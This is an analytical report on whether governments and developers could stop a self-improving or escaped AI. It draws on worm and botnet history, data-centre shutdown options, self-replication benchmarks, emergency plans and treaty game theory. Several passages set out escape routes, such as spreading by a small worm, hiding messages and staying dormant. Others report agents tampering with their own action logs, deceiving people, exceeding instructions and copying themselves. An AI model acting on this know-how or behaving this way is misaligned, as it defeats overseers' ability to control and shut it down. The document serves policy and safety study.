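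In May 2000 a program called ILOVEYOU spread as an email attachment that looked like a love letter. When someone opened it, the program overwrote files and sent itself to everyone in their address book. It reached tens of millions of computers within days. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against writing or spreading such a program. Prosecutors tried charges meant for credit card fraud and soon had to drop them. The country passed a computer crime law the following month, too late to apply to him.

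WannaCry, in May 2017, showed that governments can also contribute to the problem. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them, and it spread using an attack tool that the NSA had developed, kept secret and then lost to a group that published it. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's National Health Service trusts. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, stopped most of the spread within hours. He had found an unregistered web address in the program's code and bought it to study the infections, without knowing that WannaCry would shut itself down if the address responded. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which no court could easily punish.

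Police have become better at acting together. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet of about 1.6 million infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. The authorities then used those servers to send the infected computers an update that removed the program on 25 April. But police had not caught Emotet's main operators, and in November researchers found it spreading again with help from another botnet, TrickBot. The operation had interrupted Emotet for about ten months, which benefited potential victims of fraud. In the fastest projections of AI self-improvement, a delay that long would also be valuable if people used it well.

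### How fast a worm can spread

Officials had weeks or months to respond to Emotet but almost no time to respond to Slammer, a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to do harm, but its traffic overloaded networks, which caused flight cancellations and put some of Bank of America's cash machines out of action.

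A simple equation from the study of infectious disease describes how such a worm spreads. Let i be the share of vulnerable computers already infected, and let b be the average number of vulnerable computers that each infected one reaches per second. Then

di/dt = b × i × (1 − i)

At first i is tiny, so almost every vulnerable computer the worm reaches is uninfected, and the number of infections doubles every (ln 2)/b seconds. Later, more of its attempts reach computers that are already infected, and growth slows.

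Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of computers infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. That makes b about 0.08, so each infected computer infected another roughly every 12 seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers. Growing from one computer to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes if nothing slows the spread. With the slowdown in the equation, half of the computers would be infected after 2.3 minutes, and 90% about 27 seconds later.

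It actually took roughly ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by the same research group, shows that the equation fits for about the first 40 seconds. After that, the worm's own traffic began to slow its spread. The program was only 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single message, which each infected computer sent out as fast as its connection allowed. Within three minutes, the infected computers were trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and many networks had no capacity left.

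Network staff at many sites were blocking Slammer's messages within an hour, which is quick by human standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every computer it could. Blocking it was unusually easy because it used a channel that few important services needed. If Slammer had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm itself.

Moore and colleagues' *Internet Quarantine* estimated how quickly defenders would have to respond to a worm to keep infections below 1% for a day. It simulated worms that resembled Code Red, which had infected about 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. If defenders blocked the addresses of infected computers, they had to react to each infection within 20 minutes. If they could recognise the worm's content and block it everywhere, they had two hours. For a worm that sent out 1,000 probes a second,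 defenders had two minutes. By the study's formula, infections from such a worm would double about every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly Slammer's pace.

These times assume that every network takes part and is alerted to the worm at the same moment. The 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but when only they blocked a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red, it still infected at least 18% of vulnerable computers. More than 5,000 smaller customer networks acting together were much less effective than the 100 largest, because most traffic has to pass through the large networks.

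Defenders could have prevented most of the infections without reacting to the worms. In each case below, Microsoft had published a fix before the worm began to spread.

| Worm | Fix published | Worm appeared | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 2001 | July 2001 | About 360,000 |
| Slammer | July 2002 | January 2003 | At least 75,000 |
| Conficker | October 2008 | November 2008 | Several million |
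| WannaCry | March 2017 | May 2017 | More than 200,000 |

People were slow to install these fixes even after an attack. It took 16 days for most of the computers vulnerable to Code Red to be patched, and thousands were still unprotected after six weeks. The immune system that Kurzweil admired could produce a fix in days or even in advance, but it had no quick way to get people to install it.

### Why infections last

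Conficker is the best-studied example of what happens after defenders have won. Every day, its infected computers looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses generated by a formula. The criminals behind it could send instructions by registering just one of these addresses, so defenders had to block all 250. Microsoft, internet registries, antivirus companies and academics formed a group that worked out the formula and blocked the addresses. The criminals then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected computers update each other directly. The group made mistakes on two days in March 2009, which let the criminals update some of the infected computers, but it mostly kept them out, and they eventually gave up.

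Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied six years of records from 62 countries and found that nearly a million computers were still infected at the end. In the median country, the number of infected computers fell by 37% a year. At that rate, it falls by 90% in five years and 99% in ten.

Germany, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Ireland and the Netherlands had set up national programmes to speed up the cleaning of infected computers. These typically told internet providers which customers had infected computers, so that the providers could warn and help them. The programmes had no visible effect on how fast Conficker spread, how many computers it infected at its peak, or how quickly the number fell. This may be a slightly harsh test, because providers had little reason to act against a botnet that nobody controlled any more, and staff at the German programme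 said that much of the country's response had come before the programme opened.

Other differences between countries mattered more. Unlicensed software use and the general level of computer development together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and unattended cleaning were among the strongest tools available. Finland had consistently low infection rates, and its authorities and internet providers had worked together since 2005 to notify users and clean infected machines, so a long-running national effort may help after all.

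Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, has survived an attempt to delete it from the inside. In late 2023 an unknown party sent out a program that removed Mozi from infected devices and took its place. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, close to earlier counts. Nobody seems to be running the botnet. Each infected device stores a copy of Mozi and passes it to others through old security flaws, and people keep connecting devices that have those flaws. Mohammed and colleagues warn that the original operators might be able to revive the botnet.

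### Where the comparison breaks down

Slammer could spread in minutes because it was tiny. The weights of the largest open models take up a terabyte, more than two billion times as much space as Slammer. Uploading one copy at 100 megabits a second would take 22 hours. If the number of copies doubled every 22 hours, 16 doublings would take about two weeks, compared with 2.3 minutes for Slammer. Between data centres with connections 100 times faster, the 16 doublings would take less than four hours, but only if enough suitable computers were available to receive the copies.

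A self-improving AI probably would not find a similar supply of neglected machines, because each copy would need a server with several expensive AI chips. Mozi can run on a home router whose owner never thinks about it. Conficker's victims often had no idea that anything was wrong, and some ignored repeated warnings. Someone who has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for an AI server, or who rents it out by the hour, has a much stronger reason to notice that it is doing unexplained work. But hijacked cloud accounts sometimes run up large bills before anyone looks, so this protection is far from complete.

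An AI could get around the size limit by leaving its weights on a few servers and writing a small worm to take over ordinary computers. Those computers could not run the model, but the AI could use them to hide its messages, store pieces of its weights or steal money to rent more chips. The history of malware would then apply almost directly, except that a capable AI would be writing the worm.

Viruses also have far more possible authors than frontier models do. Anyone with a laptop can write a virus, including a student in a country that has no law against it, but only a handful of companies can currently train a frontier model, and governments know where they are. The decades of failure to stop virus writers are therefore weak evidence about whether a government could stop one of these companies. They are better evidence about what would happen after the weights had leaked, or after better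 methods had made dangerous models cheap enough for many groups to train.

These virus cases make controlling a self-improving AI system look too easy, because most of the programs could not change. Slammer's author made two mistakes in the code that chose its targets, and they stayed in the worm until the end. WannaCry kept checking a web address that anyone could register, and stopped if it got a response. Mozi still relies on a fixed set of old flaws. Conficker was harder to stop because the people behind it changed their methods when defenders blocked them. A capable AI system could make such changes itself, many times a day. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and some AI systems have copied themselves in experiments.

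Such a system might also try to avoid notice. Moore and colleagues noted that a more sophisticated worm than Slammer could have stopped sending messages after ten minutes and stayed dormant on 75,000 computers. Defenders might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Slammer was noticeable because it flooded the network, which an AI with any understanding of its situation would avoid doing.

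The best argument for extending Kurzweil's optimism is that defenders can use AI too. They could find flaws before attackers do and install fixes without waiting for people. But Kurzweil assumed that both sides had the same tools. In an intelligence explosion, the most capable system might be the one defenders were trying to stop, and their own models might be months behind it.

A partial failure could also do far more harm with an AI than with a virus. A million leftover Conficker infections are mostly a nuisance, because defenders control the addresses from which the infected machines would receive commands. An AI that could plan for itself would not need commands from an operator. Even one surviving copy could start again if it found money and chips, though with only a few chips it would probably improve much more slowly than it had on its developer's hardware. Virus defences improved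 by trial and error, with a new institution or product after each disaster. People would have fewer chances to learn this way with AI if the first serious failure did lasting harm.

### Which lessons carry over

Governments have never eliminated computer viruses, mostly because anyone can write one and owners of infected computers often don't notice or care. Neither reason applies to a self-improving AI that is still running in a frontier developer's data centre, so the virus record is almost no evidence that a government could not switch it off there.

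The history supports pessimism about recovering every copy of a program once it has spread widely. Defenders needed years to clean up most of Conficker, even though they controlled the botnet's communications and faced no active opponent. A government should therefore put much more effort into keeping a model's weights from leaving the developer than into planning to recover them. WannaCry suggests that a government would also have to guard any dangerous model it seized, or any copy it kept to study, better than the NSA guarded its attack tools.

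The evidence about speed also applies to AI, although AI weights would spread far more slowly than Slammer. An organisation that needs an hour to notice a problem and agree on a response cannot stop a process that finishes in ten minutes. Any response needed that quickly, such as cutting a data centre's outside connections, must be automatic and already in place. Somebody also has to check that it is installed, because a shutdown procedure that exists only in a company's safety policy would be much like the Microsoft fixes that went unused.

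The most encouraging result is that a few well-placed organisations can do more than thousands of others. In simulations, the 100 largest networks limited the spread of worms better than 5,000 smaller ones did, and a small group that could block web addresses took the Conficker botnet away from the criminals who ran it. For AI, the well-placed organisations are the cloud companies and data centre owners that control most of the chips. They could limit what copies of a model could do without finding every copy, as long as they kept most of them from getting enough chips to run.

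## Stopping a system that is running or has spread

How hard it would be to cut a dangerous AI off from chips depends on where its weights are and who is running them. If it runs only in its developer's data centres, someone can switch those off. If people have copied the weights, someone first has to find the copies. If the system can rent or break into computers by itself, it might keep making new copies during the search.

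### While it runs only at its developer

The developer's own engineers can usually act fastest. They can end the system's jobs and cancel the passwords and keys its agents use, while other services keep running. But they do this through software, and AI now writes much of a frontier developer's software. An agent with enough access might delay a stop command or restart a job afterwards. It could do much less to interfere with a switch that a person pulls by hand.

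| Action | Who can take it | Rough time to take effect | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending jobs and cancelling the agents' access | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | Little, if staff know which jobs to end |
| Disconnecting the site from outside networks | Data centre operator or its network providers | Minutes if rehearsed, otherwise hours | Every online service at the site |
| Switching off power inside the building | Staff on site | Seconds to minutes | Every machine on that supply |
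| Cutting the grid supply | Power company | Hours or days | The whole site, and perhaps its neighbours |

Cutting the grid supply works slowly because many ordinary large data centres store enough generator fuel for roughly a day or more. A government that needed to act quickly would do better to send people to the building, where they could switch off the generators too.

Disconnecting a data centre from the network keeps a system from sending its weights elsewhere, but the agents inside can continue their research. Disconnection can also lock out the people trying to regain control. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet. The engineers' tools relied on the same network, so the company had to send staff into the buildings, and the outage lasted about six hours.

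Shutting down a building full of research machines can be done without much harm to anyone else, but shutting down a cloud company's site is more disruptive. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites for much of a day. Developers could make a halt less disruptive by keeping research agents in separate halls with their own power switches and network connections. If a developer refused to cooperate, officials would need legal authority and simultaneous help from the owners of all the sites it uses, because the developer could otherwise move the work from one site to another.

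Agents might also be running somewhere in the company without its knowledge, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a "rogue deployment". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' written reasoning. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. Passages quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* add that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

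A determined developer could therefore probably have switched off its agents in early 2026. The finding is weaker evidence about later models, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. METR also let companies withdraw silently from the exercise, so a company with worse results might not appear in the report.

### After people have copied the weights

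A developer might delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it. Barnett explains that ordinary training already makes many copies, because the weights sit on many chips at once and developers save extra versions along the way. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but no test can rule out a copy on another disk, since a disk stored in a drawer uses no power and sends no messages.

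Tamper-proof records of the training run would not prove that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. Someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off while running, and the developer is best placed to do this because it has the machines. Someone may also have moved a copy elsewhere before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, he wants governments to monitor what the developer runs from then on, even if it says it has deleted the model.

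Weights can spread quickly once they leave a company. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove every copy. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a small group had the weights, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

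A government in this position would have to control the use of the model instead. It could ask cloud companies to look for the model on their machines, order websites to stop hosting it, and prosecute people who ran it. This would keep the model away from most businesses, but not from a foreign state or a criminal group with its own server. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The government would at least be dealing with people, whom it can arrest, bargain with or deter.

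### Whether models can copy and sustain themselves

To spread without people's help, a system would have to get hold of its weights, find computers to run them on, install itself there and keep running. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on tests of these skills by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

In April 2025 AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The five frontier models it tested could rent machines from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. By that summer two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on 11 of the groups, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were still better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI had simplified the tasks and saw no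 model try to replicate without being told to.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a second computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy, all in one run. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions. Success rates rose steeply within a year.

| Model | Released | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
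|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

These models were copying the weights of Qwen, an openly published Chinese model, because they had no access to their own. Their scores therefore measure how well they could break in and install a model, but are weak evidence of whether they could escape from their developers. Qwen models did copy their own weights, and a fairly small one, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In one demonstration, after a single instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Air and colleagues then ended the experiment.

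The targets were much easier to attack than real ones. Each had one simple, deliberate flaw and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agent which computer to attack. Every target had chips that could run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable, poorly protected servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. But they tested no model released after early May 2026, so the scores probably understate what the best models could do by December.

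A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before someone removes it, and shrinks if each makes fewer. A copy that attacks n suitable servers, with probability p of success on each, makes n × p new copies on average. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to find more than three servers as easy to attack as the test ones for the population to grow. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so the supply of easy servers would limit growth much more than the speed of copying.

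A system with money could also rent chips honestly. The chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so running a copy would cost no more than about $50 a day. A model that needed eight newer chips would cost roughly $500 to $800 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. Cloud companies could make this harder by checking their customers' identities and sources of money, though an AI could pay a person to open the account.

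A system would not become more capable just by copying itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) showed experimentally that tiny models can rebuild themselves with inherited variations and so evolve, but large, capable models do not evolve this way. To improve, a large model would have to copy its weights and then train the copy further, which would be slow on a few rented servers.

### Last resorts against worldwide spread

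In late 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considered an extreme case in which an AI had spread around the world, could survive without human maintenance and threatened an imminent catastrophe. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools as responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

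A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work against data centres, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. People would also lose the electricity and computers they needed to fight the AI, and the AI might recover from backups.

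The internet has few central points of control, and many of the companies that carry its traffic are outside the United States. Shutting down even part of the internet would disrupt payments, public safety and military communications, and a capable AI might still find routes that people do not normally use. At best, a shutdown would keep the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

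Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, although they are highly speculative. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Giving this second tool enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might let it escape control too, but strict limits might make it lose. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use chips in machines it had broken into.

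Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, but says they would probably be better options when officials know which sites to target. His pessimism therefore does not apply to a system that has not left its developer. It applies only partly to an escaped model that depends on rented servers, since ordinary investigators could trace some of the payments.

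### Plans for a loss-of-control emergency

Governments have only recently begun to plan for AI emergencies. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to prepare for them as it does for terrorism and pandemics, and included loss of control as one of three scenarios. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That listing does not specify which machines officials should switch off.

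*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies had no common framework for these incidents. They did not agree on which warning signs mattered most and had no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls might also be too weak to contain an out-of-control system. Somani and colleagues recommend shared definitions, regular exercises and containment measures that developers can use quickly.

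*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Real officials would first have to work out whether an AI, a foreign state or a criminal group was responsible. Switching off a developer's data centres would achieve little if the attack came from elsewhere.

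*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for the response itself, and sorts measures by how much else they would shut down. The mildest affect no more than one data centre. The next level includes closing cloud regions and cutting networks. The most severe would shut down power supplies and factories, and could kill many people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher expects few cases between the mildest and most severe levels, because a system that cannot be contained within one data centre has probably already spread to many places.

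He also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If interactions between several AI systems run out of control, an automatic breaker can separate them, and engineers can restart them after finding the fault. If an AI is working against its operators, each restriction has to stay in place until someone has confirmed that the AI is gone. Otherwise a dormant copy could restart when the network came back. Replacing all the affected computers and networks would be safest, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do it.

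The plan does not explain how officials would detect an incident and confirm what was happening. This is a serious gap, because Gruetzemacher says officials would need extremely high confidence before cutting power on a large scale, and admits they might not get it quickly. His proposals for reducing the harm of a shutdown are easier to adopt. Food reserves, medicine stocks and backup power would save lives in other disasters too, and officials who knew that hospitals could cope would be more willing to order a shutdown.

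### The case for halting earlier

All these plans require someone to recognise the danger in time to act. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this would fail with a sufficiently capable AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody should build one with anything like current methods.

Salib accepts that an AI with goals its developer did not intend might find it useful to resist shutdown. If it understood its situation, it would also have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it. It would resist openly only once it expected to succeed, so the first clear evidence of danger might come too late to act on. On this argument, governments have to halt development while the evidence is still ambiguous.

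The AI might also prevent a halt without openly resisting it. It could offer a cure for a disease or an advantage over a rival state, exaggerate the harm that switching it off would cause, or give officials false information. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation. Persuading a government to drop an emergency order is very different, but officials who already relied on an AI for advice would be easier to persuade than strangers.

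Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that officials will act early without pressure. The book's online supplement *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes policymakers who assume companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who assume regulation will solve the problem. If each group waits for the other, neither acts on ambiguous evidence.

Yampolskiy (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, but starts by noting that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligent machine. He argues that they cannot fully control one, and regards confinement, off switches and tripwires as temporary measures at best. He thinks that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when human survival is at stake. By that standard, even an off switch that worked for years would be inadequate.

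The evidence so far fits parts of the argument. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Because a system that hid its intentions perfectly would also show no such cases, good behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system has that aim.

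Researchers can learn more by reading a model's written reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks, so a model would have struggled to plan something complicated without leaving traces. AISI warns that this may change as models learn to do harder work with fewer written steps.

### What a more capable system would still need

However clever an AI is, it needs chips and electricity, and a way to buy or take them. Gruetzemacher argues that people do not have to outsmart such a system if they build defences on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. Cutting the power stops a machine from computing, but the people and software that control the power are a weak point. An AI may persuade an operator not to turn it off, or move its weights elsewhere first. Automatic breakers cannot be persuaded, and they should disconnect the system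 by default if someone tampers with them, but developers would have to install them before the system became capable enough to interfere.

Defenders would also have AI. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, because both are largely digital. They add that AI may far surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics well before it does so generally, which would give society more time. This argument is strong if several developers have similarly capable models, or if defenders have many more chips than the escaped system, but weaker if the system is far ahead of every other model. If defenders used a copy of the same model, it might also share the original's unwanted goals.

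The most encouraging reply is that less capable systems will probably fail first, and visibly. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents left their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and impersonated its administrator. In another, agents that AISI was testing invented human identities to deceive people. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person. The objection is reasonable because an agent can break rules to finish a task without trying to preserve itself, and such an agent is easier to shut down than one that is trying to survive.

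Such failures are useful only if people hear about them and respond. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before disclosing it. Developers may also respond by training away the behaviour they can see, which could leave a model that is better at concealing it. Air and colleagues report that, as tests showed rapid progress in self-replication, Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI stopped using it to decide whether to release a model. The companies may have had good reasons, but outsiders lost two early warnings that would have required a response.

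In September 2026 the U.S. Senate's subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR's president stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

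## Whether states could restrain one another

A government that could stop every developer on its own territory would still have no power over those in other countries. If it halted research at home, a rival country might catch up or take the lead. Its government has the same worry about halting, so both may continue even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

### Why a state may not stop alone

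Suppose two states, A and B, can each halt or continue advanced AI research. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each state, with A's score first.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had halted.

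Inspection can change this. Suppose both have agreed to halt, and A will resume its own research if it catches B cheating, early enough to deny B any advantage. B then gets 1 if A catches it and 4 if A does not. If v is A's chance of catching B, cheating is worth on average

4 × (1 − v) + 1 × v = 4 − 3v

B gets 3 by keeping the agreement, so it gains by cheating only if v, the chance that A catches it, is below one third. Such a low chance of detection would be enough only because winning the race is worth just 4 to B. If B thought winning would be worth 100, A would need a 98% chance of catching it. The reliability inspectors need therefore depends heavily on how much power governments expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to give its owner.

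Belief in a shared danger changes the scores themselves. Suppose both governments think that any state that continues may build an AI nobody can control, and that this risk costs both of them d points no matter who takes it. With d at 2, the table becomes

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now prefers to halt if B halts, and to continue only if B continues. This is the stag hunt that Salib described. Halting gains A d − 1 points if B also halts, and costs A 1 point if B does not. If p is the chance that B halts, A should halt when p × (d − 1) is more than 1 − p, which simplifies to

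p > 1/d

If d is 2, A must be more than 50% confident in B. If d is 4, 25% is enough, so the more frightened governments are, the less they need to trust each other. If d is 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough.

Officials may also fear defeat as much as disaster. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They worry that governments would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of setting fire to the atmosphere.

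### How long a leader could hold back

A state that is ahead can pause and stay ahead if the pause is shorter than its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

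Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even harder for the leaders to sustain a pause alone. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If American developers paused and a Chinese company caught up and published its model, people everywhere could use it, and no government could recall it.

Overtaking the leaders would probably take longer than catching up with them. A follower can catch up by copying methods and training on the leader's output. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to find the next advance themselves, often with fewer chips.

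The leading country may be able to pause briefly without losing its lead. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched a plan in which the United States promises to stop frontier development for one month when an expert panel decides that an intelligence explosion is beginning. During that month, countries that had also verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons and other urgent matters. The United States would probably keep the final say.

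Forethought accepts that the plan could fail if the leader were only a few months ahead, and that a country about to become far stronger than the others might ignore any agreement it had signed. It expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, and suggests that the negotiations could include guarantees, such as an agreement to develop AI further only through an international collaboration. It also argues that the United States would have reason to pause, because rivals would then be less likely to steal the weights or attack first. With a lead of about six months, the United States could pause for one such month and stay ahead, but not for a long series of them. START I, a nuclear treaty between two countries, took nine years of intermittent talks, so the convention could realistically do little more than approve texts that officials had drafted beforehand.

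### Treaties to halt or slow development

Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, have drafted a complete treaty for a longer halt, and Barnett's plan for a training limit comes from this draft. The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The draft relies on the two to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI services or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does at its nuclear sites.

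Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, further training of existing models above 10^23, and research that makes AI more capable in general. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. An international technical body would keep a register of chips and review the training code and data. In an emergency it could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

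The two powers would also use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so as written, either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. Even so, no state has requested one since that treaty took effect in 1997.

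A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to announce its target and its conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never signed it, which would have made no such promise.

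Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the halt might last for decades. They suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as exchanging information, and adding restrictions as support grows.

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a slowdown instead of a halt. Its scenario, Plan A, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. According to Axios' *First look*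 (2026), companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly.

If the deal broke down, Plan A would rely on what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The name suggests that each side could destroy the other's AI chips, so neither could expect to gain by leaving. Inspectors would have a harder job than under a ban because they would have to judge whether permitted research was moving too fast.

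The two proposals also differ on secrecy. Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, whereas Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to share research that improves AI's general capabilities. Openness makes it harder to build a secret lead and gives other countries a reason to join, but it also gives better training methods to anyone with unmonitored chips. Openness is therefore riskier if dangerous models soon need little compute.

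### What nuclear inspections achieved

Barnett uses the START treaties as evidence that states can accept intrusive inspections even when they deeply distrust each other. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to Scher and colleagues, each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The United States and Russia both met the limits by the December 2001 deadline.

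Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. An AI inspector would similarly aim to measure how much training a data centre was doing without seeing the company's methods.

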